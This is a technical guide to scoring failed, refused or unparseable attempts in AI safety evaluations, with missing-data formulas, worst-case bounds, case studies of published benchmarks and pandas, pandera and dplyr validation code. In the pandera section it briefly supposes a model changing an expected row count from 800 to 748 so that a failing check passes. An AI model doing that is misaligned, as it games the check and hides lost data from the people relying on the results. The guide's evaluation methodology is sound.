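*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) kept failures in the denominator for one measure and left them out for others. Models were asked whether a statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, meant the same as the original mathematical claim. Of the 197 cases, 110 contained a mismatch.

For accuracy, the researchers counted a failure to give a valid judgment as wrong. They left failures out of precision (the share of reported mismatches that were real), recall (the share of real mismatches that the model reported) and F1, which combines the two. They also tried two prompts. The short one asked for a single word, while the long one asked for a structured analysis in JSON. The small model Gemma 4 E4B gave these results:

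| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Valid judgments, out of 197 | 188 | 42 |
| Accuracy, all cases | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| Recall, valid judgments only | 21.2% | 57.7% |
| F1, valid judgments only | 0.326 | 0.667 |
| Mismatches found, out of 110 | 22 | 15 |

The last row follows from the published figures. The long prompt more than doubled the F1 score, but the model found fewer mismatches with it. Its recall of 57.7% means it found 15 of the 26 mismatches on which it gave a valid judgment. It gave no valid judgment on the other 84.

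Qiu and colleagues disclose this exclusion by printing the number of valid judgments beside the higher F1 score and warning that the score doesn't represent an improvement across the full test.

The published results don't show why so many judgments were missing. Possible causes include malformed JSON and cases that were too long for the model. The long prompt added only about 490 tokens to each case, so input length can't explain much of the difference. The requested format or the length of the analysis seems a more likely cause.

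### Why safety tests need different rules

How a refusal should count depends on the test. On a knowledge test, a refusal is a failure to answer, so a script that excluded refusals would remove failures. On a test with harmful requests, a refusal is the desired result, so the script would remove successes. An over-refusal test measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that may sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and the script would always report a rate of zero.

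The format of an answer also matters more in some tests than in others. A knowledge test may reasonably require a single letter. But instructions for making a weapon are harmful whether or not the model puts them in valid JSON, so a safety evaluator should grade the content.

Scoring every error as zero is another rule that works only in some settings. The developers of Zed, a code editor with AI features, adopted it for their evaluations. Syvokon's *eval*, which describes a change to Zed's code, explains that the summaries had silently skipped evaluations that returned an error, for example because of a mismatch with a model's API format. The new code scores each of these evaluations 0% and records a failed check named "no-unhandled-errors", so the cause remains visible.

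The change makes sense for a product, because a user who hits such an error gets no help from the editor. It would be a mistake in a script that codes harmful responses as 1 and harmless ones as 0, because each crash would count as a harmless response and more crashes would make the model look safer.

Undelivered attacks, such as the 39 in the benchmark that Shaw audited, need their own rule. The agent's behaviour is not evidence of safety or harm in these cases, because the attack never reached it. Counting these attempts as harmless makes the agent look robust, and counting them as harmful records successful attacks that never happened.

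If a provider's content filter blocks a response, how to count it depends on what the team is testing. The block is a harmless outcome in a test of the whole service's safety, but if the team is testing the safety of the model without the filter, it doesn't know what the response would have been.

### A decision table for the evaluation plan

The team should choose its rules before it sees any results, because afterwards it can easily justify whichever rule gives the number it prefers. With the Gemma results, for example, someone who favoured the short prompt could have reported accuracy, and someone who favoured the long one could have reported F1.

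The table below gives a suggested starting rule for each kind of failure, and its last column is for the team's decision. The team reports "unscored" attempts but leaves them out of the rate. It should also decide what share of unscored attempts would be too high to publish a comparison.

| What happened | Knowledge test | Harmful-request test | Over-refusal test | Team's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
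| Model refused | Wrong | Harmless | Refusal | |
| Model returned an empty answer without an error | Wrong | Harmless, with a separate count | Not a helpful answer, with a separate count | |
| Model used the wrong format | Wrong if the task requires the format; otherwise grade by hand | Grade the content | Grade the content | |
| Model reached its output limit | Wrong if there is no final answer | Grade the text produced | Grade the text produced | |
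| Provider's filter blocked the response | Wrong for the service; unscored for the model | Harmless for the service; unscored for the model | Refusal for the service; unscored for the model | |
| Grader's verdict was unreadable | Regrade the saved response, then grade by hand | Same | Same | |
| API or test software failed | Fix and rerun; unscored if it fails again | Same | Same | |
| Attack never reached the model | Not applicable | Fix and rerun; otherwise unscored | Not applicable | |
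| Item was faulty | Remove it for every model | Same | Same | |

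## How lost data raises or lowers a safety score

Even with sensible rules for failed attempts, some attempts usually end up without a verdict. Their effect on the score depends on how many there are and how much they differ from attempts with verdicts.

### The error formula

Suppose a team plans N attempts and m of them end up unscored. The script reports r, the rate among the N − m attempts with a verdict. Let q be the rate the team would have found among the unscored attempts if it had been able to judge them. The full rate, over all N attempts, is a weighted average of the two:

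full rate = [(N − m) × r + m × q] ÷ N

Subtracting this from r gives the error:

reported rate − full rate = (m ÷ N) × (r − q)

The error in a reported harm rate equals the share of attempts without a verdict multiplied by the difference between the harm rates of the scored and unscored attempts. Suppose 10% of attempts are unscored, and 8% of the scored attempts but 38% of the unscored ones are harmful. The error is 0.1 × (8 − 38), or −3 percentage points, so the team reports 8% when the full rate is 11%.

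If the unscored attempts resemble the rest, even a large loss leaves the rate about right, though less precise. A small loss can't change the rate much, however unusual the lost attempts are; losing 1% of the data can't move it by more than one percentage point.

An analyst who has counted the attempts knows N, m and r but not q. Since q must be between 0% and 100%, the error has limits. If a model rarely gives harmful responses, lost data can make it look much safer than it is but only slightly more dangerous. For example, if the reported harmful-response rate is 2% and 5% of attempts are unscored, the reported rate can be at most 0.1 percentage points too high but up to 4.9 points too low.

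### Hand grading reverses the ranking of A and B

In the invented comparison, the script left out 36 of model A's responses and 4 of model B's because the grader's verdict was unreadable. Suppose a person now grades these 40 responses and finds that 27 of A's 36 and 3 of B's 4 are harmful:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported rate | 44 ÷ 352 = 12.5% | 60 ÷ 396 = 15.2% |
| Harmful responses found by hand | 27 of 36 | 3 of 4 |
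| Rate after hand grading | 71 ÷ 388 = 18.3% | 63 ÷ 400 = 15.8% |

Model A now looks worse than model B. A's 12 API errors are still missing, so its denominator is 388.

The reversal happened because the grader failed more often on A's responses than on B's, even though harmful responses made up the same share of the failures for each model. That share, q, is 75%. Failures could be concentrated this way if harmful answers were long and the grader reached its output limit while discussing them. The grader's output was unreadable for 9.3% of A's 388 responses, which gives an error of 0.093 × (12.5 − 75), or −5.8 points. It was unreadable for only 1% of B's responses, which gives an error of −0.6 points.

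### Why a larger sample does not remove the error

More attempts reduce the random variation in a score, but they don't change either factor in the formula. If the team sent 100 times as many requests and the grader failed just as often on the same kinds of response, m and N would both grow 100-fold, so m ÷ N would stay the same.

With 352 verdicts, A's reported 12.5% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. With 35,200 verdicts, the margin would shrink to about 0.35 points. The team would then be more confident in a range of roughly 12.2% to 12.8%, even though the rate after hand grading would still be 18.3%. Grading the 36 unreadable cases by hand would improve the accuracy of A's score more than sending thousands of new requests.

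### Worst-case bounds

The team can work out how wrong the score could be before anyone grades by hand. It counts every unscored attempt as harmless to get the lowest possible rate, then as harmful to get the highest. These two rates are called worst-case bounds, and they require no assumption about why the data are missing. The economist Charles Manski developed this method for missing outcomes around 1990, notably in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*.

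| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before hand grading | 11.0% to 23.0% | 15.0% to 16.0% |
| After hand grading | 17.8% to 20.8% | 15.8% |

Model A's first range runs from 44 ÷ 400 to 92 ÷ 400 because 48 of its attempts have no verdict. The width of the range is always the share of attempts without a verdict (m ÷ N), which is 12 percentage points here. A's range contains all of B's, so we can't tell from the scored data alone which model is safer on these 400 requests.

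The team can also calculate what it would take to reverse the ranking. A would have the higher rate if more than 20 of its 48 unscored attempts (about 42%) were harmful, even if all 4 of B's were too. In this example the ranking does reverse, because 27 of the first 36 of these attempts from A turn out to be harmful. The team might have considered that unlikely, since only 12.5% of A's scored attempts were harmful.

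After hand grading, only A's 12 API errors remain ungraded. Even if all 12 would have been harmless, A's rate would be 71 ÷ 400, or 17.8%, still above B's 15.8%, so the API errors can't restore the original ranking.

The bounds cover only the uncertainty from missing verdicts on these 400 requests. If the requests are a sample from a wider range, there is also sampling error, and a gap of 2.5 points between two models with about 400 attempts each is not statistically significant. A team could say that A did worse on this test but would need more requests to show that A is generally less safe.

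### When dropping refusals makes a model look more dangerous

Lost data made model A look safer, but it can also make a model look more dangerous. Suppose a test has 400 questions about hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible. A model answers 240 correctly, gets 80 wrong and refuses the other 80. Its accuracy is 240 ÷ 400, or 60%. If the script drops the refusals, it reports 240 ÷ 320, or 75%. In the formula, m ÷ N is 20%, r is 75% and q is 0%, so the error is +15 points.

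Unlike on most tests, higher accuracy here is a bad sign, because it means that the model gives out more dangerous information. Dropping refusals raises accuracy and so makes the model look worse. The mistake could also make a successful safety measure look harmful. Suppose an earlier version of the model answered all 400 questions and got 260 right, or 65%. Developers then trained it to refuse some of them, which lowered its accuracy to 60%. A script that drops refusals would instead show a rise from 65% to 75%.

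The 60% measures what the model reveals when asked directly. A team may instead want to measure what the model could reveal if somebody got around its refusals. The 80 refusals should then count as unscored attempts rather than wrong answers, because the model might have been able to answer those questions correctly. This gives worst-case bounds of 60% and 80%. The lower bound assumes that the model could not have answered any of the refused questions correctly, which would be a risky assumption in a safety assessment.

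### Which way the error goes

A higher score means more danger when the test counts harmful behaviour or the ability to cause harm. It means less danger when the test counts harmless behaviour or successful protection. In both cases, losing attempts that would have lowered the score makes the score too high. The table applies this to some common measures:

| Measure | Higher score means | If these attempts are lost | Score is | Effect on the result |
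|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate or attack success rate | More danger | Refusals | Too high | Model looks less safe |
| Harmful-response rate or attack success rate | More danger | Harmful responses that the grader won't judge | Too low | Model looks safer |
| Harmless-response rate | Less danger | Harmful responses that the grader won't judge | Too high | Model looks safer |
| Accuracy on hazardous knowledge | More danger | Refusals | Too high | Model looks less safe |
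| Success rate on dangerous tasks, such as simulated cyberattacks | More danger | Failed attempts that ran out of time | Too high | Model looks less safe |
| Share of harmful transcripts that a monitor flags | Less danger | Long transcripts in which the monitor would have missed the harm | Too high | Monitor looks more reliable |
| Over-refusal rate | A less useful model | Refusals | Too low | Model looks more useful |

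### Three kinds of missing data

Whether q is likely to differ from r depends on why the data are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, following Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). The textbook Rubin wrote with Roderick Little made this classification standard, and *When Listwise Deletion Works* (Lin and Liu, 2026) gives brief definitions based on that textbook.

Data are missing completely at random if the chance that a value is missing does not depend on any value, observed or missing. A network failure that affects attempts regardless of the model, the request and the response would be an example. In that case q differs from r only by chance, and the reported rate has no systematic error.

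The next case has a misleading name. Data are missing at random if the chance of a missing value depends only on things the analyst can still observe. Suppose 200 requests concern chemical weapons, with a harmful-response rate of 5%, and 200 concern fraud, with a rate of 25%. The full rate is 15%. An outage then removes the verdicts for half of the fraud requests, without regard to the responses:

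| | Planned | Scored | Harmful among scored | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemical weapons | 200 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Fraud | 200 | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| All scored attempts | 400 | 300 | 35 | 11.7% |

The reported rate of 11.7% is too low because fraud now makes up only a third of the data. But the rate within each category is still correct, so the analyst can recover the correct overall rate of 15% by giving both categories their planned weight.

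Data are "missing not at random" if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after the analyst has accounted for everything observed. A grader that fails mostly on harmful responses creates this pattern. Weighting by category wouldn't correct A's score, because harmful responses would still be more likely to be missing within each category.

A results table usually can't show whether data are missing at random, because checking would require the missing values. Survey researchers often can't recover an answer that a person declined to give, but evaluators can usually grade a sample of the unscored responses from the log and estimate q directly.

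In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) applied the three categories to simulated test results. They treated slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as causes of data missing completely at random. To simulate data missing not at random, they deleted every wrong answer to certain questions, which stood in for questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms.

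Refusals fit the second simulation much better than the first, because a model refuses some questions far more than others. Even a time limit may not remove responses at random if it cuts off long ones and these are more often harmful. Qu and colleagues' statistical method still estimated the models' abilities accurately in the simulations, but the data were artificial, so we can't tell from them which pattern is common in real evaluations.

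### When complete-case analysis is valid

Dropping incomplete rows is also common outside AI research. Lin and Liu examined 158 studies of cause and effect from two leading political science journals and found that 80 of them (50.6%) stated or implied that they had used complete-case analysis, which drops any row with a missing value. Only 11 (7%) described a statistical model for filling in missing values.

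Lin and Liu asked when a regression on complete cases correctly estimates a treatment's average effect. For an AI developer, the treatment might be a safety fix and the effect a change in the harmful-response rate. A complete-case rate is correct only if q equals r, but the estimated change can be correct even when the rates with and without the fix are both wrong.

The fraud outage illustrates this. Suppose the team tests the model before and after a fix and loses half of the fraud verdicts both times. The table shows two versions of the fix, both of which lower the full rate from 15% to 10%:

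| | Before fix | After fix | Reduction in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All attempts, either version | 15.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 |
| Scored attempts, if the fix lowers both categories by 5 points | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0 |
| Scored attempts, if the fix lowers only fraud, by 10 points | 11.7% | 8.3% | 3.3 |

The complete cases give the right effect when the fix works equally well in both categories. If the fix works only on fraud, the complete cases understate its effect because they contain too few fraud requests, and the analyst has to restore the planned weights.

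Lin and Liu set out these conditions formally. First, comparisons between treated and untreated cases with the same background characteristics must still be fair after the incomplete cases are dropped. Second, the regression must combine those comparisons correctly. If the effect varies between groups, each group must also have the same weight as in the full population, and the effect within each group must be the same for complete cases as for all cases.

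They tested the first two conditions on 20,000 simulated cases with a true effect of 1. A quarter of the cases lacked a background variable, and the data were missing not at random in every version:

- When the chance of a missing value depended only on the background variable, complete-case regression gave the right answer on average. Multiple imputation, which fills gaps with several sets of plausible values, was slightly off at 1.057.
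- When it also depended on an unobserved cause of the outcome, ordinary complete-case regression gave too large an effect, but a weighted version corrected it.
- When it depended on that unobserved cause in opposite ways for treated and untreated cases, neither method worked. In two of the three groups, the estimated effect was about 2 instead of 1.

Data "missing not at random" is a warning, but it doesn't by itself invalidate a comparison. The problem is most serious when the treatment and the outcome together affect which cases stay in the data. For example, a safety fix might lead a model to surround its remaining harmful answers with long warnings, which push the grader past its output limit. Some of those answers would then be missing from the data, so the fix would appear to prevent more harmful answers than it did.

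A treatment can also change how often the parser extracts an answer. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) compared models' accuracy when their outputs were longer and shorter, and counted every answer the parser couldn't extract as wrong. On science and mathematics questions, the parser extracted an answer from only 49% of the longer outputs of the small model Gemma 4 E4B. The share was almost 39 percentage points higher for the shorter outputs, so a gain in accuracy could come from better parsing instead of better answers.

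In the most extreme case, the parser could read only 3.7% of Claude Sonnet's longer outputs on a common-sense test, so shortening the outputs appeared to raise the score by five points. The researchers decided not to report gains where the parser had read less than 95% of the longer outputs. Of the 80 combinations of model, test and condition, 45 fell below that level.

### How much data real evaluations lose

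Published loss rates vary widely, even between related models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), search patterns failed to extract an answer from 4.9% of Apertus 8B's responses to GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and from 21.2% of the larger Apertus 70B's. On an easier science test, the failure rate was 0.1% for both models, so checking the patterns only on that test would have given an analyst no reason to expect a problem.

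In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), Larson and Leach measured how unreadable answers from language models affect a score. They audited a collection of scanned documents that researchers use to test whether software can recognise letters, invoices and other types of page. They gave four language models the text of 38,377 documents with three different prompts. They first counted unreadable answers as wrong, then repeated the analysis after removing every document for which at least one prompt had produced an unreadable answer.

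A document was removed from all three prompts if the model's answer to any one of them was unreadable. This removed only 9 documents for gpt-oss-20b but 2,771 (7.2%) for Mistral 7B, whose accuracy rose by about three points on every prompt. According to the formula, Mistral 7B must have classified roughly a fifth of the removed documents correctly, which is possible because a document removed for one unreadable answer could still have correct answers on the other prompts.

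The ranking of Mistral's three prompts didn't change, and neither did the direction or statistical significance of any comparison between prompts for the other models. But lost data was relatively unlikely to distort these comparisons, because Larson and Leach removed the same documents from all three prompts. It could more easily distort a comparison between models. With the third prompt, Mistral scored 55.1% and Qwen 3 32B scored 58.6%. If a script had dropped unreadable documents for Mistral but counted them as wrong for Qwen, most of that gap would have disappeared.

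Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, studied models as graders. The experiment tested whether a model's yes-or-no verdict on an item changes after a conversation full of earlier verdicts. It covered 12 models and 84,088 responses, of which 5,965 (7.09%) contained no readable verdict. The share depended on the condition:

| Earlier verdicts in the conversation | Responses without a readable verdict |
|---|---:|
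| None | 9.71% |
| Mostly "no" | 6.29% |
| Mostly "yes" | 7.38% |
| Evenly mixed | 6.96% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, so the data are not missing completely at random. Two models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, produced about two thirds of the unreadable responses, often by saying that the answer depended on something. Such answers seem most likely for borderline items. That matters because the earlier verdicts had about twice as much effect on items where the model was already uncertain.

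Temkit excluded the unreadable responses and found a small average effect of 0.17 standard deviations. Temkit then calculated worst-case bounds by giving every unreadable response the answer that would most weaken the effect, then the answer that would most strengthen it. The effect kept the same direction but ranged from 0.025 to 0.32, an almost 13-fold difference. Temkit argues that neither extreme is plausible, since all 5,965 responses would have to push the result the same way. That is a fair reason not to treat the bounds as likely values, but the data can't rule them out.

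A grader may also refuse to give a verdict. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether rewording the instructions changed the verdicts of 25 models. In one task, the models had to choose which of two passages about COVID-19 was more relevant to a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 249 of 1,000 requests for a verdict, and another 168 of its responses were unreadable, which left 583 verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5% of requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

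Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that rewording the instructions can change whether a grader answers at all. Refusals are then part of the effect under study, and dropping them hides it in part. Because of the refusals, they could say only that Sonnet's agreement with itself across the two wordings was between 48.6% and 74.6%. When they compared the three Claude models on only the items all three had answered, the estimated effects of rewording barely changed. Which items went unanswered therefore seems to have mattered less here than the wide bounds would allow.

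The passages came from medical research, but a safety grader has to read much more sensitive material, such as requests for help with causing harm. If the grader refuses most often when a response contains dangerous detail, most of the missing verdicts will be "harmful" ones, and the model under test will look safer. *JudgeSense* did not test this, but it shows that the choice of grader alone can change the loss from nothing to a quarter of the data.

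### Parse errors in a test of harmful requests

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about safety scores. Zhang collected responses from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded every response with 12 differently worded prompts that shared a definition of harm.

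Six models, 400 requests and 12 prompts should give 28,800 judgements, but the paper reports 28,812. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though one extra response graded with all 12 prompts would account for it. Zhang excluded 4.6% of the judgements because of parse errors, which left 27,485.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 points. To check whether the exclusions had influenced such swings, Zhang recalculated them with every parse error counted as harmless, then with every one counted as harmful:

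| Model under test | Swing in main results | Check: excluded | Check: counted as harmless | Check: counted as harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.2 | 25.0 | 24.9 | 25.2 |
| GLM-5 | 18.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 17.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.8 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 14.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Mean | 13.4 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

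The first two columns of figures should match, because both exclude parse errors, but for GLM-5 they are 18.6 and 6.4. The check probably covers a different set of judgements. Zhang also ran a supplementary analysis that divided the prompts among three grader models, where the largest swing was 25.0 points and the mean was 11.4. The check's figures of 25.0 and 11.5 are much closer to those than to the main results. If the check covers the supplementary analysis, the paper has no such check for its main results, although the text presents this one as covering them.

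Zhang concludes that the main findings hold under all three treatments of parse errors. The treatment made almost no difference for DeepSeek V3, but counting parse errors as harmful more than doubled the swing for MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1. Both of these models had low harmful-response rates, so a few extra harmful verdicts made a larger relative difference. Zhang calls counting parse errors as harmless the "conservative" treatment. It hardly changes the estimated swings, but it is the most lenient way to judge whether a model is safe.

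Zhang also reports that the share of parse errors was similar for all 12 prompts, between 3.6% and 5.4%, and suggests that the errors were approximately random with respect to the prompts. This is evidence about m ÷ N but not about q, because the grader could fail equally often with every prompt and still fail mainly on harmful responses.

Losing 4.6% of judgements is enough to make the order of models with similar scores uncertain. With one of the prompts, GLM-5 had a harmful-response rate of 15.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 16.8%. If each model lost the average share of judgements, their worst-case bounds would overlap, at about 14.3% to 18.9% for GLM-5 and 16.0% to 20.6% for Sonnet. DeepSeek V3's rate with the same prompt was 29.0%, so it would still look less safe than both, however an average share of parse errors was counted.

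## Row counts and assertions that stop the script

An analyst who knows how many attempts the data should contain can make the script stop when the count is wrong. The usual tool is an assertion, a line of code that stops the script when a stated condition is false. Checks during the analysis reduced silent errors in the experiments by Yan and colleagues, but a count check is useful only if the expected count is correct.

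### Start from the plan

The expected number of attempts is models × items × repetitions. For models A and B it is 2 × 400 × 1 = 800. All three numbers should come from the evaluation plan, or from the item file that the team used to start the run. If the script counted the items in the results table, an item missing from both models' results would also be missing from the expected count. Third Bit similarly recommends comparing counts with a total from an independent source. In Zhang's study of judge prompts, such a check would have stopped the script, because there were 28,812 judgements and the design allowed for only 28,800.

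The row count can be correct even when a row is missing, because a duplicate can take its place. The script should build a list of expected keys (here the model, item and repetition) and check that each appears exactly once. This works only if an identifier always refers to the same item. *Best Practices for Evaluations*, written for the Inspect Evals collection of tests, recommends identifiers that stay the same when the dataset is shuffled.

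If the team later removes a faulty item, it should change the plan and record why, so that the expected count changes for a stated reason and not because the data shrank.

### A checked script for models A and B

The script below assumes that each attempt has a `verdict`, which may be empty, and a `reason` for any empty verdict.

```python
from collections import Counter
from itertools import product
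import pandas as pd

# The plan. None of these values comes from the logs.
MODELS = ["A", "B"]
ITEMS = [f"{n:03d}" for n in range(1, 401)]    # "001" to "400"
REPETITIONS = [1]
PER_MODEL = len(ITEMS) * len(REPETITIONS)      # 400
MAX_UNSCORED = 20                              # per model, 5% of 400

def require(condition, message):
    if not condition:
        raise ValueError(message)

def show(step, table):
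    counts = table.groupby("model").size().reindex(MODELS, fill_value=0)
    print(step, counts.to_dict())

def check_attempts(df):
    # Every planned attempt appears exactly once, and no others appear.
    planned = set(product(MODELS, ITEMS, REPETITIONS))
    found = Counter(zip(df["model"], df["item"], df["repetition"]))
    missing = planned - set(found)
    unplanned = set(found) - planned
    repeated = [key for key, n in found.items() if n > 1]
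    require(not (missing or unplanned or repeated),
            f"Keys: {len(missing)} missing, {len(unplanned)} unplanned, "
            f"{len(repeated)} repeated")

    # Every attempt has a permitted verdict or a known reason for having none.
    empty = df["verdict"].isna()
    tally = pd.DataFrame({
        "verdict": df["verdict"].isin(["harmful", "harmless"]),
        "unreadable": empty & (df["reason"] == "unreadable"),
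        "api_error": empty & (df["reason"] == "api_error"),
    }).groupby(df["model"]).sum()
    print(tally)
    require((tally.sum(axis=1) == PER_MODEL).all(),
            "Some attempts have neither a verdict nor a known reason")
    return tally

df = pd.DataFrame(attempts)
show("Loaded:", df)
tally = check_attempts(df)

scored = df[df["verdict"].notna()]
show("With a verdict:", scored)

# No model has too many attempts without a verdict.
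unscored = PER_MODEL - tally["verdict"]
require((unscored <= MAX_UNSCORED).all(),
        f"Too many unscored attempts: {unscored.to_dict()}")

print((scored["verdict"] == "harmful").groupby(scored["model"]).mean())
```

With the original data, the script prints this and stops:

```
Loaded: {'A': 400, 'B': 400}
       verdict  unreadable  api_error
model
A          352          36         12
B          396           4          0
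With a verdict: {'A': 352, 'B': 396}
ValueError: Too many unscored attempts: {'A': 48, 'B': 4}
```

The outcomes add up to the planned number for both models: 352 + 36 + 12 = 400 for A, and 396 + 4 + 0 = 400 for B. The script stops because A has 48 unscored attempts and the limit is 20, so it never prints the misleading comparison of 12.5% for A with 15.2% for B. After a person grades the 40 responses with unreadable verdicts, A has 12 unscored attempts, and the script prints rates of 18.3% for A and 15.8% for B.

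If the 12 API errors had never entered the table, the script would have stopped earlier and reported 12 missing keys. The analyst could then have looked up those attempts in the logs and added a row for each, with a reason.

The `show` function prints the number of rows per model before and after the script removes anything. A longer script should call it after every filter and join. `groupby` alone would leave out a model that has lost all its rows, so the `reindex` call makes `show` print a 0 for that model.

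### Checking a join

Code that joins two tables should state how many rows may match. For example, in a join of a table of attempts to a table of categories, many attempts can share an item, but each item should have one category. In pandas, passing `validate="many_to_one"` to `merge` stops the script if an item appears twice in the category table.

The option tests only whether keys are unique, so it doesn't detect attempts that have no category at all. For that, the script needs `indicator=True`, which adds a column called `_merge` that records whether each row's key was in the left table, the right table or both. *Validating a merge* treats these as two separate tests and recommends running both on every merge:

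```python
merged = attempts.merge(categories, on="item", how="left",
                        validate="many_to_one", indicator=True)
unmatched = merged[merged["_merge"] == "left_only"]
require(unmatched.empty, f"{len(unmatched)} attempts have no category")
```

The left join keeps the unmatched rows in the table so that the script can count them.

Both tests are necessary in the earlier example in which 20 duplicates hid the loss of 20 attempts:

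| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 rows after an inner join | Passes |
| `validate="one_to_many"` | Passes, because each item has only one attempt |
| `validate="many_to_one"` | Stops, because 20 items have two category rows |
| `validate="many_to_one"` after somebody deletes the duplicates | Passes, although an inner join now keeps only 380 attempts |
| Left join with a check for `left_only` rows | Stops, because 20 attempts have no category |

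The second row shows that declaring the wrong relationship can be as bad as declaring none. Declaring `"many_to_many"` is even weaker, because pandas accepts it but checks nothing.

An analyst can find the missing keys with two other join types in current versions of pandas. `how="left_anti"` returns the attempts without a category, and `how="right_anti"` returns the categories without an attempt. In the example, the first would list the 20 lost attempts and show that 10 of them were harmful.

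Empty keys need a separate check before the join. Pandas matches them with each other, so an attempt without an item identifier can match a category row without one, and the `_merge` value for the resulting row is then "both".

R users have similar options. According to dplyr's *Mutating joins*, `relationship = "many-to-one"` stops the script if an attempt matches several category rows, but ignores attempts with no match. `unmatched = "error"` covers those:

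```r
inner_join(attempts, categories, by = "item",
           relationship = "many-to-one", unmatched = "error")
```

In an inner join, `unmatched = "error"` stops the script if either table has unmatched rows. If the category table legitimately includes items from other tests, `unmatched = c("error", "drop")` applies the check only to the attempts. In a left join, `unmatched = "error"` checks only the category table, because a left join never drops an attempt. An attempt with no category would pass the check and could disappear at a later filter.

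By default, dplyr drops unmatched rows from an inner join without a warning. It does warn about a many-to-many match, in which rows in each table match several rows in the other. The 20 duplicated categories wouldn't trigger this warning when joined to a table with one attempt per item, but they would if the table held both models' attempts.

### Describing the whole table with pandera

pandera is a Python library that compares a table with a written description called a schema. This schema covers most of what the script above checks:

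```python
import pandera.pandas as pa

schema = pa.DataFrameSchema(
    {
        "model": pa.Column(checks=pa.Check.isin(MODELS)),
        "item": pa.Column(checks=pa.Check.isin(ITEMS)),
        "repetition": pa.Column(checks=pa.Check.isin(REPETITIONS)),
        "verdict": pa.Column(checks=pa.Check.isin(["harmful", "harmless"]),
                             nullable=True),
    },
    checks=pa.Check(lambda table: len(table) == 800, ignore_na=False),
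    unique=["model", "item", "repetition"],
)
schema.validate(df, lazy=True)
```

If the table has 800 rows, no key is repeated, and every part of each key is on the permitted list, then each of the 800 planned attempts appears exactly once. With `lazy=True`, pandera reports all the failures together instead of stopping at the first.

The check needs the setting `ignore_na=False`, which is easy to overlook. According to pandera's *Validating with Checks*, the library by default drops every row with an empty cell before it runs a check on the whole table. If `verdict` were the only column with empty cells, the default check would count 748 rows instead of 800 and fail even when no rows were missing. If a model then changed 800 to 748 to make the check pass, the expected count would leave out the 52 unscored attempts.

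Another pandera option, `drop_invalid_rows=True`, can make validation itself a cause of silent data loss. It removes rows that fail a check on their values instead of raising an error, according to pandera's *Dropping Invalid Rows*. If the grader wrote "Harmful" with a capital letter for 20 of model A's 44 harmful responses, pandera would delete those 20 rows, and A's rate would fall from 44 ÷ 352 (12.5%) to 24 ÷ 332 (7.2%). The documentation also warns that pandera may remove the wrong rows if row labels repeat, which can happen easily when a script stacks one model's table on top of another's.

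The `validate` function can also check only the first rows, the last rows or a random sample. This saves time with very large tables, but a few hundred or a few thousand attempts are quick to check in full.

### Which failures should stop the script

A failed check should stop the script if the condition must hold in any correct analysis. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) makes a similar distinction for SilentGuard, a system that checks the data an AI agent receives from online services. Its exact checks hold for any service that works correctly, so they can't give false alarms. Its learned checks are patterns that happened to hold in earlier data. If SilentGuard has learned a pattern from only a few examples, it leaves the data visible and adds a warning.

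SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate of a learned check as 1 ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of correct examples in which the pattern held. If fewer than 3% of attempts were unscored in each of a team's last eight runs, a check based on that pattern would have an estimated false-alarm rate of 10%, so a warning is more suitable than stopping the script. After 98 such runs, the estimate would be 1%.

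For a safety evaluation, the division might look like this:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| A planned key is missing or repeated, or an unplanned key appears | Stop |
| A verdict is not on the permitted list | Stop |
| Verdicts, unreadable outputs and errors don't add up to the attempts | Stop |
| A join breaks its declared relationship or leaves an attempt unmatched | Stop |
| Unscored attempts exceed the team's limit for any model or category | Stop |
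| Unscored attempts are within the limit but more common for one model | Warn |
| The harmful-response rate is far from that of the previous version | Warn |
| The category table has items that nobody tested | Warn |

pandera stops at a failed check by default but can issue a warning instead if the programmer sets `raise_warning=True`. Its documentation advises against this setting for any condition that the data must meet to be valid.

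Warnings work only if somebody reads them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs with language models. In one, a component couldn't find a file and stopped filtering its data. It logged this, but nobody read the message for five days. An analysis script should therefore write its warnings into the same file as the rates, so that anyone who copies a rate also sees them.

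### A limit on total loss can hide a concentrated one

A limit on unscored attempts should apply to each model and category separately. Suppose a team sends 400 requests to each of two models and accepts a loss of up to 5%. Fifty of the requests concern biological weapons. The grader refuses to judge 36 of model A's responses, all of them in this category:

| Attempts counted | Planned | Unscored | Share | 5% limit |
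|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Both models | 800 | 36 | 4.5% | Passes |
| Model A | 400 | 36 | 9% | Stops |
| Model A, biological weapons | 50 | 36 | 72% | Stops |

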